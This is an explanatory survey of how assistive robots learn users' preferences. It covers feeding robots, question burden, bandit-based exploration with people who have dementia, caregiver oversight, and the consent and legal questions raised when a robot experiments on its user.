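NASA-TLX also misses part of the burden, because it has no question about interruptions or about how tired someone still is an hour later. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study in which people taught a household robot about objects, added nine questions to the usual six, including three about interruption. Another three covered the work of recalling the context of a question, but the answers to them were so inconsistent with one another that the researchers analysed them separately. Participants answered all fifteen questions after each of three rounds, which would itself be tiring for many users of assistive robots.

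### Why there were 153 comparisons

Pairwise comparison did badly partly because the researchers asked for every pair. Participants took about 44 seconds per comparison. At that pace, the time a user needs depends heavily on what the robot is trying to find out:

| Number of options | Compare every pair | Rank all the options | Find one favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 comparisons, 26 min | At least 19, 14 min | 8, 6 min |
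| 18 | 153 comparisons, 112 min | At least 53, 39 min | 17, 12 min |

The user finds a favourite by comparing two options, keeping the winner and comparing it with the next. Each comparison eliminates one option, so she needs eight comparisons for nine options, such as three speeds at three distances. That would take about as long as free feedback did.

The shortcut works only if her preferences are consistent, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Shankar and colleagues did not want to assume this, so they compared every pair. Their example is a user who likes a robot to be fast or silent but not both. Her preferences are still consistent. She could rank fast and talkative first, slow and silent second, slow and talkative third, and fast and silent last, and three comparisons would find her favourite. If someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, comparing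 every pair would reveal the cycle, but the robot would still have to decide what to do.

A stronger reason for asking more questions is that people make mistakes. Suppose the user picks the wrong option one time in ten. In a knockout arranged like a tennis tournament, her favourite among nine has to win at least three rounds, and its chance of doing so is at most 73%. If she settles each match by the best of three answers, the chance rises to as much as 92%, but she makes about 17 comparisons on average.

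A robot can also choose comparisons based on what it expects to learn from them. Shankar and colleagues consider even this method too demanding, but they did not test it. Several of the earlier studies with able-bodied volunteers used fifteen such questions, which would have taken the Pittsburgh participants about 11 minutes. That is still longer than free feedback, so the researchers may be right, but they can't establish that from a half-hour of exhaustive comparisons.

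### From remarks to decision trees

Participants' free feedback ran from 4 words to 226, with an average of 73. A program built on language models turned it into settings for the robot:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the feedback together with the user's background and a description of one phase of the task. It sorts the facts under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a person's abilities, values, habits and surroundings.
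2. It infers rules, each with a reason. In the paper's example, the robot keeps a medium distance by default but a large one when it approaches from the side, because a user who has had a stroke feels uncomfortable with it there. The model works through the phases in order, taking its earlier rules into account.
3. It rewrites the rules as three decision trees, one for each setting. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what is happening, and every path through it ends at a level such as "slow".
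4. The program repeats all of this ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scores the form of the results. Each question should concern one observable fact, "yes" and "no" should have separate branches, and every path should end at a permitted level. The program keeps the best set, or calls for a human if none is perfect.

The method uses the therapists' framework because the same request can have different causes. Someone may want a slow robot because she moves slowly herself or because a fast one frightens her. In pilot tests, Shankar and colleagues found severe errors when the model produced trees directly from remarks, but they did not measure how much the extra step of using the framework helped.

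GPT-5.1 ignores whether the rules make sense for the user. A tree that sends a fast robot to someone who asked for a slow one gets full marks if its branches are in order. People therefore had to check the content:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three occupational therapists | The reasoning behind the rules | All three ratings within one point of each other in 28 of 30 cases |
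| Two experts | Whether the trees matched the rules | All 42 rules matched |
| The same three therapists | Whether the trees were safe and followed the user's wishes | Within one point in 90% of cases |
| The ten participants | Whether the settings suited them, and whether they understood them and would use the robot | Most agreed |

The therapists' ratings were generally favourable, but agreement within one point on a five-point scale is a weak standard. They also objected that the model misused some clinical terms and that the finished rules could not reduce the announcements as a user became more comfortable with the robot.

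The 42 rules average about four per person, too few to cover speed, distance and announcements in every phase, so the model must have filled in much of the rest. Participants approved the planned settings but never saw a robot follow them. Nobody showed them another person's settings to test whether they would approve those too. Shankar and colleagues also did not check the trees against settings from the other two methods, partly because no participant had finished the comparisons. Their study measured how tiring each method was, but not which one best discovered what people wanted.

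### Whether users notice

An experiment with real robot arms came closer to testing this. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) asked thirty people how they wanted a robot to feed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on their foot and help them into a jacket. For each task, participants chose the robot's speed, how much it should talk and one other setting, such as how near the spoon should come. They chose from words such as "slow" without seeing the speeds first.

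The robot then did each task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the participant's choices and the other followed deliberately different ones. In the third, both runs were the same and neither followed the choices. Participants said which run had used their preferences, or that they were not sure. They were right 67% of the time for feeding, 80% for the shoe and 70% for the jacket, compared with 33% for random guessing.

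They were wrong most often when neither run had followed their choices. Some later explained that they had believed one of the runs must be theirs, although the researchers had warned them that neither might be. If people can believe a robot followed their wishes when it did not, the approval of the Pittsburgh participants is weaker evidence than it seems.

Canal and colleagues also asked whether the interaction was "more pleasant when it was using the preferences". Agreement averaged 4.0 out of 5 when one run had used them and 3.3 when neither had, though the difference was not significant for feeding. The wording suggests which answer the researchers hoped for, and separate ratings of the two runs would have been more convincing. Because the other run went against people's choices, the study also can't show how much better a personalized robot is than one with sensible default settings.

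All thirty participants were able-bodied and aged 20 to 39, although some pretended to have an injured arm or foot. The researchers judged the robots too immature for dependent users, and worried that tests in a care home would cause stress and false hopes. They argue that if people who can move out of the way reject a robot, dependent people probably will too. That is reasonable, but acceptance by someone who can pull her head back from a spoon is weak evidence that someone who can't would accept the robot too.

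### How often a feeding robot should ask

A feeding robot could ask a question before every bite, so even small questions add up over a meal. Designers usually invent the penalty for asking, as in the worked examples for the drink robot. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) estimated it from people's ratings in *To Ask or Not To Ask*.

For an hour and a half, participants answered a robot's questions online, often while doing sums or transcribing a video, and rated their workload after each question. Fourteen had mobility limitations and 89 did not. Three occupational therapists took part with one arm held bent to imitate the effects of a stroke. Workload averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the disabled participants and therapists, and 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the workload question was worded slightly differently for each group.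 Disabled participants rated how "mentally or physically" demanding a question was, while the others rated only how "mentally" demanding it was.

The robot has six ways to spear a piece of food. It estimates each one's chance of success, with a margin for uncertainty, and asks the user which to use if

optimistic estimate for the second-best way − pessimistic estimate for the best way > w × predicted workload

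Suppose the robot gives a tilted fork a chance of 0.6 and a vertical one 0.5, each plus or minus 0.2. The left side is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With w at 1, the robot asks when it predicts a workload below 0.3. That prediction depends on the questions the robot has already asked.

In simulation, the robot behaved very differently depending on whose ratings it had learned from and how much weight the designers gave to picking up food:

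| Ratings from | Weight on success | Share of foods it asked about | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without limitations | 0.7 | 87% | 67% |
| Disabled people and therapists | 0.7 | 33% | 34% |
| Disabled people and therapists | 0.8 | 80% | 56% |

The robot designed to spare disabled users the burden of questions also missed more of their food, and a slight change in the weight largely reversed this. Even after measuring that burden, a designer still has to decide how many questions are justified to get a bite.

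Nineteen people then tried a real robot with plates of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. When the robot asked about all three foods, it picked up 2.68 of them on average, and people rated their mental workload 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it chose what to ask about, it averaged 1.74 questions and picked up 2.53 foods, with a workload rating of 2.3. When it never asked, it picked up 2.00 foods, and the rating was 1.2. If the robot that chose its questions kept asking at the same rate, it would ask roughly 15 in a meal of 25 bites, though it should need fewer as it learned.

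Only one of the nineteen had a disability, multiple sclerosis, and reported a low workload with all three versions. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions were simple to answer and that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find a robot's questions less of a burden. A failed bite could matter more to such a user than an extra question.

Being asked can also be welcome, because it gives the user a say. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had ten people with mobility impairments try a robot that let them choose how to spear the food, how to bring it to the mouth and when. Other versions made one of these decisions for them. Participants had no clear preference for the versions that asked less, although a study of ten people could miss a modest preference. They preferred to give instructions by voice when eating alone, but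 rated a screen more highly in company.

The robot in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, requires the user to select every bite on a picture of the plate. Most users, who normally depend on caregivers to eat, thought it gave them more independence and control than a caregiver does. One disabled member of the team had explained the appeal of such a robot: "it would be me feeding me".

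Other users wanted the robot to interrupt them less. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that people can adjust in ordinary language during a meal. A language model turns each request into changes to the robot's program, and a safety check keeps those changes within limits. Two disabled members of the research team each ate three meals with it at home. One told it to stop showing "continue" pages between steps, and later to "be quiet and do not talk at all". The other set it to continue by itself after 100 seconds instead of asking, but then spent a dinner with company watching the countdown. This user planned to set a much longer countdown next time.

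Their average workloads were low, at 22 and 7 out of 100, though both users had helped design the robot. The meals also exposed a kind of error that the experts in Pittsburgh did not find in their 42 rules. One user asked to press a button after taking a sip, and the language model applied the button to the fork and the face wipe as well. The user found the error by asking the robot how it was set up, and corrected it after several attempts. A user who can't easily ask follow-up questions might have had to put up with it.

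*WAFFLE* (2025) lets users adjust the balance between waiting and acting. Its robot uses wearable sensors to predict when someone is ready for a bite, and the user sets how assertively it acts on that prediction, from 1 to 5. Two people with motor impairments tested it at home. One used only level 1, while the other tried 1, 3 and 5 and chose 5, so no single fixed level would have matched both choices.

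### Who takes part

Half of the 87 papers reviewed by Nanavati and colleagues had no disabled participants. Nearly all the early studies of what users need included disabled people, but only 14 of the papers contained such a study. Most tests of working systems involved only people without disabilities. Some researchers called these tests preliminary, but the reviewers found few follow-ups with the intended users. They warn against generalizing from non-disabled volunteers, and against assuming that users want whatever the researchers happen to measure, such as speed.

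More recent projects often consult many disabled people but let only a few use the robot. Banerjee and colleagues collected ratings from 14 people and tested the robot with one. Jenamani and colleagues discussed videos of their robot with 21 people and used it to feed two. All ten participants in Pittsburgh had paralysis, but none used the robot. Nanavati and colleagues recommend remote and video studies because disabled people can join them more easily. They also call for more trials in the places where people would use the robots.

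Even the Pittsburgh study included only people who could speak or type. The program handled mildly slurred speech, but the researchers did not test it with anyone with severely impaired speech. A user who produces five words a minute would need almost 15 minutes to give the average 73 words of feedback. Although most participants found free feedback less demanding than a questionnaire, she might find it much easier to answer a questionnaire by pressing a switch.

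People with cognitive impairments were also largely absent. The Pittsburgh participants scored close to the maximum for understanding and communication, and Canal and colleagues wanted volunteers with "full cognitive capacities". According to Nanavati and colleagues, researchers design socially assistive robots for people with dementia, among other main groups, while work on physically assistive robots concentrates on motor impairments, blindness and old age.

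## Trial and error with people who have dementia

A person with advanced dementia may be unable to compare two videos or explain what she wants, so a robot has to learn mostly from how she reacts. *Self-learning algorithms for the personalised interaction with people with dementia* (Steenwinckel, De Backere and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot of this kind, designed at Ghent University for nursing-home residents who wander or become aggressive. The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, would go to an agitated resident and try to calm her, for instance by bringing up a happy memory. Residents respond to different things, so it would try its options and learn which one worked.

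### Choosing how to calm someone

The researchers treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem. The robot is the player, each way of calming the resident is an option, and her reaction determines the reward. Several times during an interaction, software estimates whether she looks neutral, happy, surprised, angry or sad, and assigns each estimate a confidence score. Neutral and happy readings raise the reward, and the other three lower it. If three quarters of the readings are neutral or happy, with an average confidence of 0.8, and the rest have an average confidence of 0.6, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45.

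The robot must balance repeating what has worked against trying something else. A greedy rule always repeats the action with the best estimate so far. An epsilon-greedy rule does the same but picks at random with a small probability ε, and a decaying version starts with ε at 1 and lowers it over time. The upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus for actions the robot knows little about. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

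q(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a))

Here q(a) is the robot's estimate of how well the action works, N(a) is how often it has tried it, t is the number of interactions so far, and c sets how strongly it explores. Suppose that c is 0.5 and the robot has had 20 interactions with a resident:

| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 12 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Family photographs | 5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
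| Dance | 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The robot shows the photographs, although the song has worked better, because an average from five tries is less certain than one from twelve. If c were 0.01, it would play the song instead. An action it has never tried has an infinite bonus, so the robot tries every action once before repeating any. It also never permanently stops trying an action, because ln t keeps growing. If these averages held for 300 interactions, it would dance about six times.

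Steenwinckel and colleagues tested the rules on simulated patients, with four actions and 100 interactions each. When one action worked much better than the others, the upper-confidence-bound rule found it after four interactions, the minimum needed to try all four. In another test, every action had a bad effect, and most of the rules found the one that was slightly less bad. Regret compares the robot's choice only with the best action it has, so this result is a success by that measure. But the simulated robot could not leave the patient alone or call a nurse, so it kept upsetting the patient with the least bad action. In the wider project, according to imec, the research organisation that co-funded it, a separate program decided whether to alert a nurse or send the robot.

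In the learning algorithm's only reported test with a person, a 24-year-old without dementia mimed facial expressions at a real Nao robot during 20 interactions of 30 seconds each. The researchers avoided testing the algorithms on people with dementia because it could cause them stress. The robot found the action that the volunteer was pretending to like, so the software worked, but acted expressions are weak evidence of how well it would read a frightened resident. The project did run in two nursing homes from 2015 to 2017, where caregivers or family supplied the personal memories and pastimes that the robot used. Residents distrusted visible sensors, and some ripped them off the wall.

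### Twelve upsetting interactions

Suppose a robot has five actions, and two of them always upset a particular resident while the other three never do. The number of times it upsets her over 300 interactions depends on how it explores:

| Rule | Upsetting interactions, on average |
|---|---|
| Always picks at random | 120 |
| Picks at random at first, then less and less until it stops after 100 interactions | 20 |
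| Picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise uses a harmless action | 12 |
| Tries each action once, then keeps to the best | 2 |
| Keeps to the first action that doesn't upset her | 0.5 |

The figure in the third row comes from 30 random picks, two fifths of which are upsetting. The decaying rule does more harm than the constant one here, and does all of it at the start, when the resident is least used to the robot. The figure in the fourth row holds only if her reactions are perfectly clear. If they vary so much that the robot has to try each action five times, it will upset her ten times before it settles on a choice.

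A robot that must try every action can't avoid the first harm, because it can only learn that an action upsets her by trying it. A robot that follows the rule in the last row usually avoids this harm, but it may keep playing a song that barely calms her when the photographs would have worked far better.

### Why her reactions are hard to learn from

Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, argue that most methods for learning preferences are unsuitable for people with dementia. They have built robots for this group, including Spoonbot, which uses mimicry and a person's favourite music to encourage her to eat. One of their objections is the cold start, when a robot doesn't yet know how severe someone's dementia is, how much noise and movement she can tolerate or what mood she is in, and may overstimulate or distress her while it finds out.

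Most methods also assume that preferences and abilities stay the same. Many people with dementia become more confused, anxious and agitated late in the day, which clinicians call sundowning. Suppose a song calms a resident on 90% of mornings but only 20% of evenings, while photographs calm her 60% of the time at any hour. If the robot ignores the time, the song averages 55%, so the robot settles on photographs even in the morning, when the song works better. It could learn mornings and evenings separately, but trying each of five actions once would then take ten tries instead of five. If the same two actions upset her at both times, at least four of those tries will upset her.

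What the robot learns also goes out of date as the illness progresses. Spoken reminders can help someone in the early stages, but Kubota and colleagues report that these reminders don't work in the late stages, when physical cues and sounds are more suitable.

Finally, the robot may misread a resident. Kubota and colleagues cite a finding that face-analysis software that is fairly accurate for older people without dementia is much less accurate for those who have it. The Ghent reward also counts a neutral face as a good result, so a resident who has withdrawn and stares blankly at the robot would score as calm. A resident who is in pain but doesn't show it might too. In both cases, the robot would learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

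### When the robot learns her preferences accurately

Kubota and colleagues name four risks of personalizing robots for people with dementia. Better learning reduces some of the harm but can increase the rest:

| Risk | While the robot is still learning | Once it has learned accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It overstimulates her or gives the wrong kind of help | Smaller, until her condition changes |
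| Autonomy | She can't get it to understand what she wants | It knows how to divert her from what she wants |
| Social isolation | Confusing failures lower her confidence, and she withdraws | She prefers the robot to people, or caregivers leave her with it for longer |
| Manipulative design | The company has little information to exploit | The company uses her trust to sell her things or collect private information |

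A caregiver told Kubota and colleagues about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten popsicles a day. The popsicles made her happy but upset her stomach and her blood sugar. Some caregivers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her. A robot that knew her well could more gently change the subject to one she enjoys. The researchers think this distraction could protect her health, but they admit that it still restricts her autonomy. The distraction may also be harder to resist than a refusal, because she might not notice it.

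Safer exploration would not prevent this kind of harm. A robot could learn a resident's favourite songs without ever distressing her, then use them to keep her quiet whenever the staff were busy. The remedies that follow mainly address harm from exploration, so caregivers and designers would still have to limit how the robot may use what it learns.

### Practising on simulated patients

A robot can make its early mistakes on a simulated patient. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person with dementia who has to find the items on a shopping list and then choose the right cash. At each step she can show any combination of forgetfulness, confusion, anger and disengagement, or none of them, which gives 16 possible states. The robot can say nothing, encourage her, give a hint or tell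 her what to do.

The researchers set the probabilities by hand, guided by earlier observations of people with dementia. If nothing is wrong and the robot says nothing, the user has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next step, 30% of becoming confused, 5% of becoming angry and 20% of becoming disengaged. Encouragement ends her anger 95% of the time, while hints and instructions have no effect on it. The robot earns 50 points when she completes a step. It loses 5 whenever she is angry and 1 for each of the other problems. When it helps her complete a step, it also loses 1 point for encouragement, 3 for a hint and 5 for an instruction, so that it learns to give the least help that works.

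The robot learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. One version picked an action at random 10% of the time, and another explored a lot at first and less later. Both ended with an average score of about 140 per shopping trip, compared with about 70 for a robot that always chose at random. Training took 180,000 simulated trips, which would take a real person 493 years at one trip a day.

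The robot learned to encourage her when she was angry, but in this simulation nothing else it could say would have ended her anger. Real people may find "Keep at it" irritating. The best policy also gave her a hint when nothing was wrong, because a hint prevents new forgetfulness and confusion. It raises her chance of getting through the next step without a problem to 76%, from 37% if the robot says nothing (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8). A robot trained this way would prompt real people before they had any difficulty, although Yuan and colleagues wanted it to preserve people's independence. They acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily mean better care, and that neither patients nor outside experts had evaluated the robot.

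Experts did judge the later simulator in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026). A language model played a person with Alzheimer's disease doing tasks such as taking medicine or brushing her teeth, and fourteen experts in dementia care played the caregiver. They rated the realism of 112 of its replies, and the average stayed at about 3.5 to 4 out of 5. They also commented on 20 replies, mostly the less realistic ones. Nine of these comments concerned mistakes about the task, such as planning several steps ahead, and five said that the patient was too compliant. If a robot trains with a simulated patient who rarely refuses, it gets little practice at responding to refusal and may learn that persistence works.

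Designers can also build safety into training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a dialogue agent for dementia care with a hard veto, so a good result elsewhere can't make up for a serious safety violation. The method cut the rate of catastrophic violations by 72.4%, and caregivers and experts preferred the agent in direct comparisons. More than a quarter of the catastrophic violations remained, so the agent would still need other safeguards.

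### Starting from what caregivers know

Someone who has looked after a resident for years can often say which actions would upset her. In the example with five actions, the robot picks at random 10% of the time. If a caregiver removes one of the two upsetting actions, those random picks will upset the resident 7 or 8 times instead of 12. If the caregiver removes both, the random picks won't upset her.

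Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, took this approach with real patients. Their robot guided people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment through exercises on a physical board, and it had to decide how much help to give. First, a therapist did the exercises with the patients while the researchers recorded the help each one received. The researchers then combined these records with the therapist's knowledge to build a simulator of each patient. The robot practised on the simulator before it met the person, and the simulator was updated after each session. This reduced the need for risky early exploration.

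Across two studies with 22 patients, the robot kept their performance steadier than the therapist had, and its help eventually matched what the therapist preferred. This is much stronger evidence than a test with an actor. But the patient's preferences may differ from the therapist's, and a therapist who underestimates a patient will pass that estimate on to the robot. The patients' impairments were also mild, so the results may not apply to the agitated residents whom the Ghent researchers had in mind.

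The method takes up the therapist's time before it saves any. Andriella and colleagues chose to involve the therapist only at the start because an earlier system, in which an expert guided the robot as it learned, had not significantly reduced the expert's workload. Kubota and colleagues also warn that caregivers may lack the time and technical knowledge to teach a robot. Reusing what a robot has learned from other people is one way to share the work. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, found that transferring a robot's behaviour from one group of users to another could greatly speed up learning. However, the first group still goes through most of the trial and error, and an action that suited them may upset the next person.

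### A short list of approved actions

A robot can also limit its exploration to actions that caregivers have approved. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered AI for Dementia Care*, did this for a home system that reminds people with early dementia to eat. At each meal, the system chooses a gentle signal (a scent or music), a stronger one (a light or an image) and a strongest one (a voice or a video), which gives eight possible combinations. It presents the signals in that order, waits ten minutes before moving to the next, and stops when the person starts eating. The system is not a robot, but a robot that prompts people could learn in the same way.

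The system works best with Thompson sampling, another bandit rule. It counts how often each combination has succeeded and failed at each meal. Before a meal, it draws a random number for each combination from a probability distribution based on those counts, and uses the combination with the highest number. The system therefore explores less as evidence builds up that one combination works. If one combination has succeeded six times and failed twice, and the only alternative is untested, the system tries the alternative 30% of the time. If the first has succeeded seventeen times and failed once, this falls to 10%.

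It learned simulated users' preferences within about 50 meals, or 17 days. When a user's preference suddenly changed, it needed about 50 more meals. If preferences changed every month, it would spend more than half of its time relearning them. It also did considerably worse when users responded to the right signal only 75% or 50% of the time. The reward depends only on whether the person ate, so a loud video that frightened her into coming to the table would count as a success.

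The same team later installed the system in a test home, where six care professionals, but no one with dementia, evaluated it. In Chang, Kramer and colleagues' *Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care*, one professional objected to the exploration: "Having something different every day seems really confusing to me." A person who saw an arrow today would expect one tomorrow and then hear a voice instead. Approving each signal separately doesn't solve this, because the harm comes from switching between them. The system could keep one combination for a week or two before trying another, but it would need months to try all eight.

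Caregivers could approve each experiment instead of a list of actions. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) argues that personalization often needs structured oversight from caregivers or clinicians. Its system, which has been used at several dementia-care sites, lets caregivers guide the choice of content. If a robot explores in 10% of 300 interactions with each of 20 residents, staff would need to approve 600 experiments, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each. Approving each of five actions once per resident would require only 100 decisions, but staff would have to review them as each resident's condition changed.

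### Stopping at signs of distress

A robot should stop whatever it is trying if the person becomes distressed. Chang and colleagues gave their system a "Stop" button for this. Kubota and colleagues propose that a robot also watch for signs of distress, which they count as withdrawing consent. Stopping shortens a bad experience but does not prevent it, and someone with late-stage dementia may not understand the button.

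It is also unclear what the robot should learn from having to stop. Suppose it permanently drops any action that is followed by distress, and the resident becomes distressed for some other reason in 10% of interactions. Each of the three harmless actions will then last about ten uses on average, so after roughly 30 interactions the robot will have no actions left. If it waits for several bad reactions before dropping an action, it will repeat actions that do upset the resident. Suspending the action and asking a caregiver what happened seems the best of these options, but it gives staff another task. Kubota and colleagues also warn that caregivers who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones.

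### A robot that never tries anything new

A robot with fixed behaviour can also do harm. *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation* (Kubota and Riek, 2021) describes early memory training in which everyone did the same repetitive exercises, such as memorizing a list of words. This could make both the participants and their caregivers frustrated and depressed. The paper also cites work by Tapus and others in which a robot matched the difficulty of a game to how well people with dementia were playing. The players performed better, became more engaged and enjoyed the game more.

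*Learning on the Job* (2022) gives a rough idea of what a robot might miss if its behaviour stays fixed, although its users did not have dementia. After a couple of months of exploration, a tour-guide robot kept people engaged for 22.8% more items than it had with its fixed starting behaviour.

Suppose the robot's default action calms the nursing-home resident half the time, and an action it has never tried would calm her 80% of the time. Over 300 interactions, keeping to the default would leave her agitated unnecessarily up to 90 times. If exploring upsets her 12 times, it can be worthwhile only if each upset is less than about 7.5 times as bad as one of those 90 occasions. That seems plausible if she frowns at an unfamiliar song, but not if she panics and falls.

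A cautious robot can also underestimate what a person can do. Kubota and colleagues object that most robots for people with dementia treat the condition as a series of losses. Suppose a resident fails to follow a spoken prompt on one bad evening, and the robot starts doing the task for her. If it never tries the prompt again, it won't find out that she could have managed the next morning, and she may lose the skill through lack of practice. As with the user who stopped asking for close deliveries after one went badly, a single failure ends the trials, but here the robot made the choice.

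The robot should sometimes offer a person with dementia less help than it estimates she needs. This is usually safer than trying a new form of stimulation, if the task is harmless, a caregiver is nearby and she is usually alert at that time of day. For example, the robot can put her toothbrush within reach, wait a little longer than usual and help if she doesn't begin. She may brush her own teeth, which would show that the robot had underestimated her. Otherwise, she has only waited a few seconds for help.

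## Consent and law when a robot experiments on its user

A robot that puts a toothbrush within a resident's reach and waits to see whether she uses it is running a small experiment on her. University researchers who did this in a study would normally need an ethics committee's approval and the resident's consent. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies the principles behind those requirements to autonomous experimentation, in which software experiments on its users by itself. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimizing the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. Bird and colleagues considered the matter urgent because such software affects services that large populations depend on, including healthcare.

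### Care or research

In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) points out that organizations of all kinds try things to see what happens, and that academia and medicine require informed consent but most other fields do not. For example, a new carer who plays a resident a song to find out whether it calms her does not ask her to sign a consent form.

The 1979 Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research in the United States, separates research from practice, meaning treatment intended solely to help a particular patient. Under this distinction, a doctor who tries something new on a patient is not automatically doing research. A robot that varies its speed only to find out what suits its user seems closer to practice. But a carer who picks the wrong song sees the resident's face, stops and may have to explain herself to the family, while the people who wrote the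 robot's exploration rule are not there to see how the user reacts.

Companies may also use the results to benefit people other than the user. Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan (2016), in *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, expected companies to improve their robots by running bandit algorithms on customers, which can produce knowledge about whole populations as well as about one user. If a fast approach frightens the woman with the drink, and the company uses that result to slow down next year's model, she has borne a risk for the benefit of strangers, and the company can no longer say that it was acting only for her benefit.

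In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of its operation to judge its benefits and risks, regardless of anyone's purpose. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste still is. By the same reasoning, a robot arm that has worked reliably for years is still experimental in how well it suits a new user, and it becomes so again when her condition changes.

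Treating exploration as an experiment does not mean importing every rule of research:

| Feature of research ethics | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, but the user cannot approve each action in advance if the robot chooses it from her last reaction |
| Independent review | Yes, for the robot's rules and limits, but not for every trial in every home |
| Fair selection | Between customers, since the company chooses whose homes supply the data; within one home there is nobody to select |
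| A right to stop | Yes, provided that stopping the experiment does not stop the help |
| A fixed plan for the study | No, because the robot changes its plan as it learns |

Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can govern new technology. If everyone near a planned chemical plant had to consent, any one of them could veto it, no matter how much society stood to gain. Consent also can't be informed if nobody knows the risks. The veto is not a problem in the home, because a user who refuses to let a robot experiment on her deprives other people of very little. Not knowing the risks is a more serious problem, but designers can reduce it by limiting what the robot may try.

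### The same robot in a trial and in a shop

A company can sell a robot that experiments on someone for years without any of the protections that participants received in one interview study about robots. For *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics* (2025), Dosso, Martin and colleagues interviewed seventeen people by video for up to 45 minutes each: two people living with dementia, nine care partners and six professionals. A university ethics board approved the study. Participants received the consent form at least a week ahead, then a phone call in which they could ask questions and had to explain the main points in their own words. The researchers went through consent again at the start of the interview.

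In the United States, the difference comes from the scope of the federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule. They apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for clinical studies of medical devices.

| | Federally funded university trial | Same robot, sold for home use |
|---|---|---|
| Review | An institutional review board must approve the study beforehand | No ethics board has to; if the robot is a medical device, the FDA regulates it as a product |
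| Agreement | Informed consent from the user or a legally authorized representative | Terms of sale |
| Extra protection | The board must add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making | No equivalent duty under the research rules |
| Stopping | The user can withdraw without penalty | She can switch the robot off and do without it |
| Health data | The board checks how researchers protect privacy | The federal health privacy law usually does not apply |

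Some companies have their own ethics boards, but Sedenberg and colleagues note that nobody regulates or standardizes them. Extending the Common Rule to every company might not close the gap. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and how fast one woman likes her drink delivered is not generalizable. A company that pools results from a thousand homes comes much closer to that definition, but the rule still doesn't cover it without federal money or a device study. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, argues that regulators should update the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. Exploration by a household robot is a good example of such testing.

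Sedenberg and colleagues imagine a 60-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease who uses a memory robot in a medical study, likes it and buys one. The robot now records her decline without her doctor's involvement, the company sells the data, and an insurer uses it to deny her a new life insurance policy. Some states have since addressed part of this problem. Washington, for instance, now requires a company to get a consumer's signed authorization before selling her health data.

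University researchers do not always set a good example in reporting how they treat participants. According to *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), about 12% of papers at recent meetings of AAAI and 6% at NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, reported collecting original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers gave details of ethical review, informed consent or payment. Readers cannot tell whether the other researchers skipped ethical review or obtained it without mentioning it.

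### Agreeing to actions that nobody can predict

The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The information is hard to provide when a robot learns, because even its designers don't know in advance what it will do.

In a randomized drug trial, a patient does not know which of two drugs she will receive, but she knows what both are and agrees to either. A robot that chooses among five songs can likewise tell its user what all five are. A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, but its user can agree to limits, such as no closer than half a metre and no faster than walking pace. If an assistant uses a language model to invent new actions, those actions are harder to describe in advance. Its user can agree to kinds of action, such as changes to breakfast, but a separate program would then have to check that each new action belongs to a kind she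 has accepted.

Asking before every trial would avoid the problem but take up the user's time. If a robot has 30 interactions a day with her and explores in a tenth of them, it runs about 1,100 trials a year. At 20 seconds per request, she would spend six hours a year giving permission. It seems better to ask her to agree to a range once and then announce each trial within it: "I'll come from the left today. Tell me if you'd rather have the right." She can then refuse any trial without having to approve each one. This rules out unannounced probing movements, since she cannot refuse an experiment she doesn't know about.

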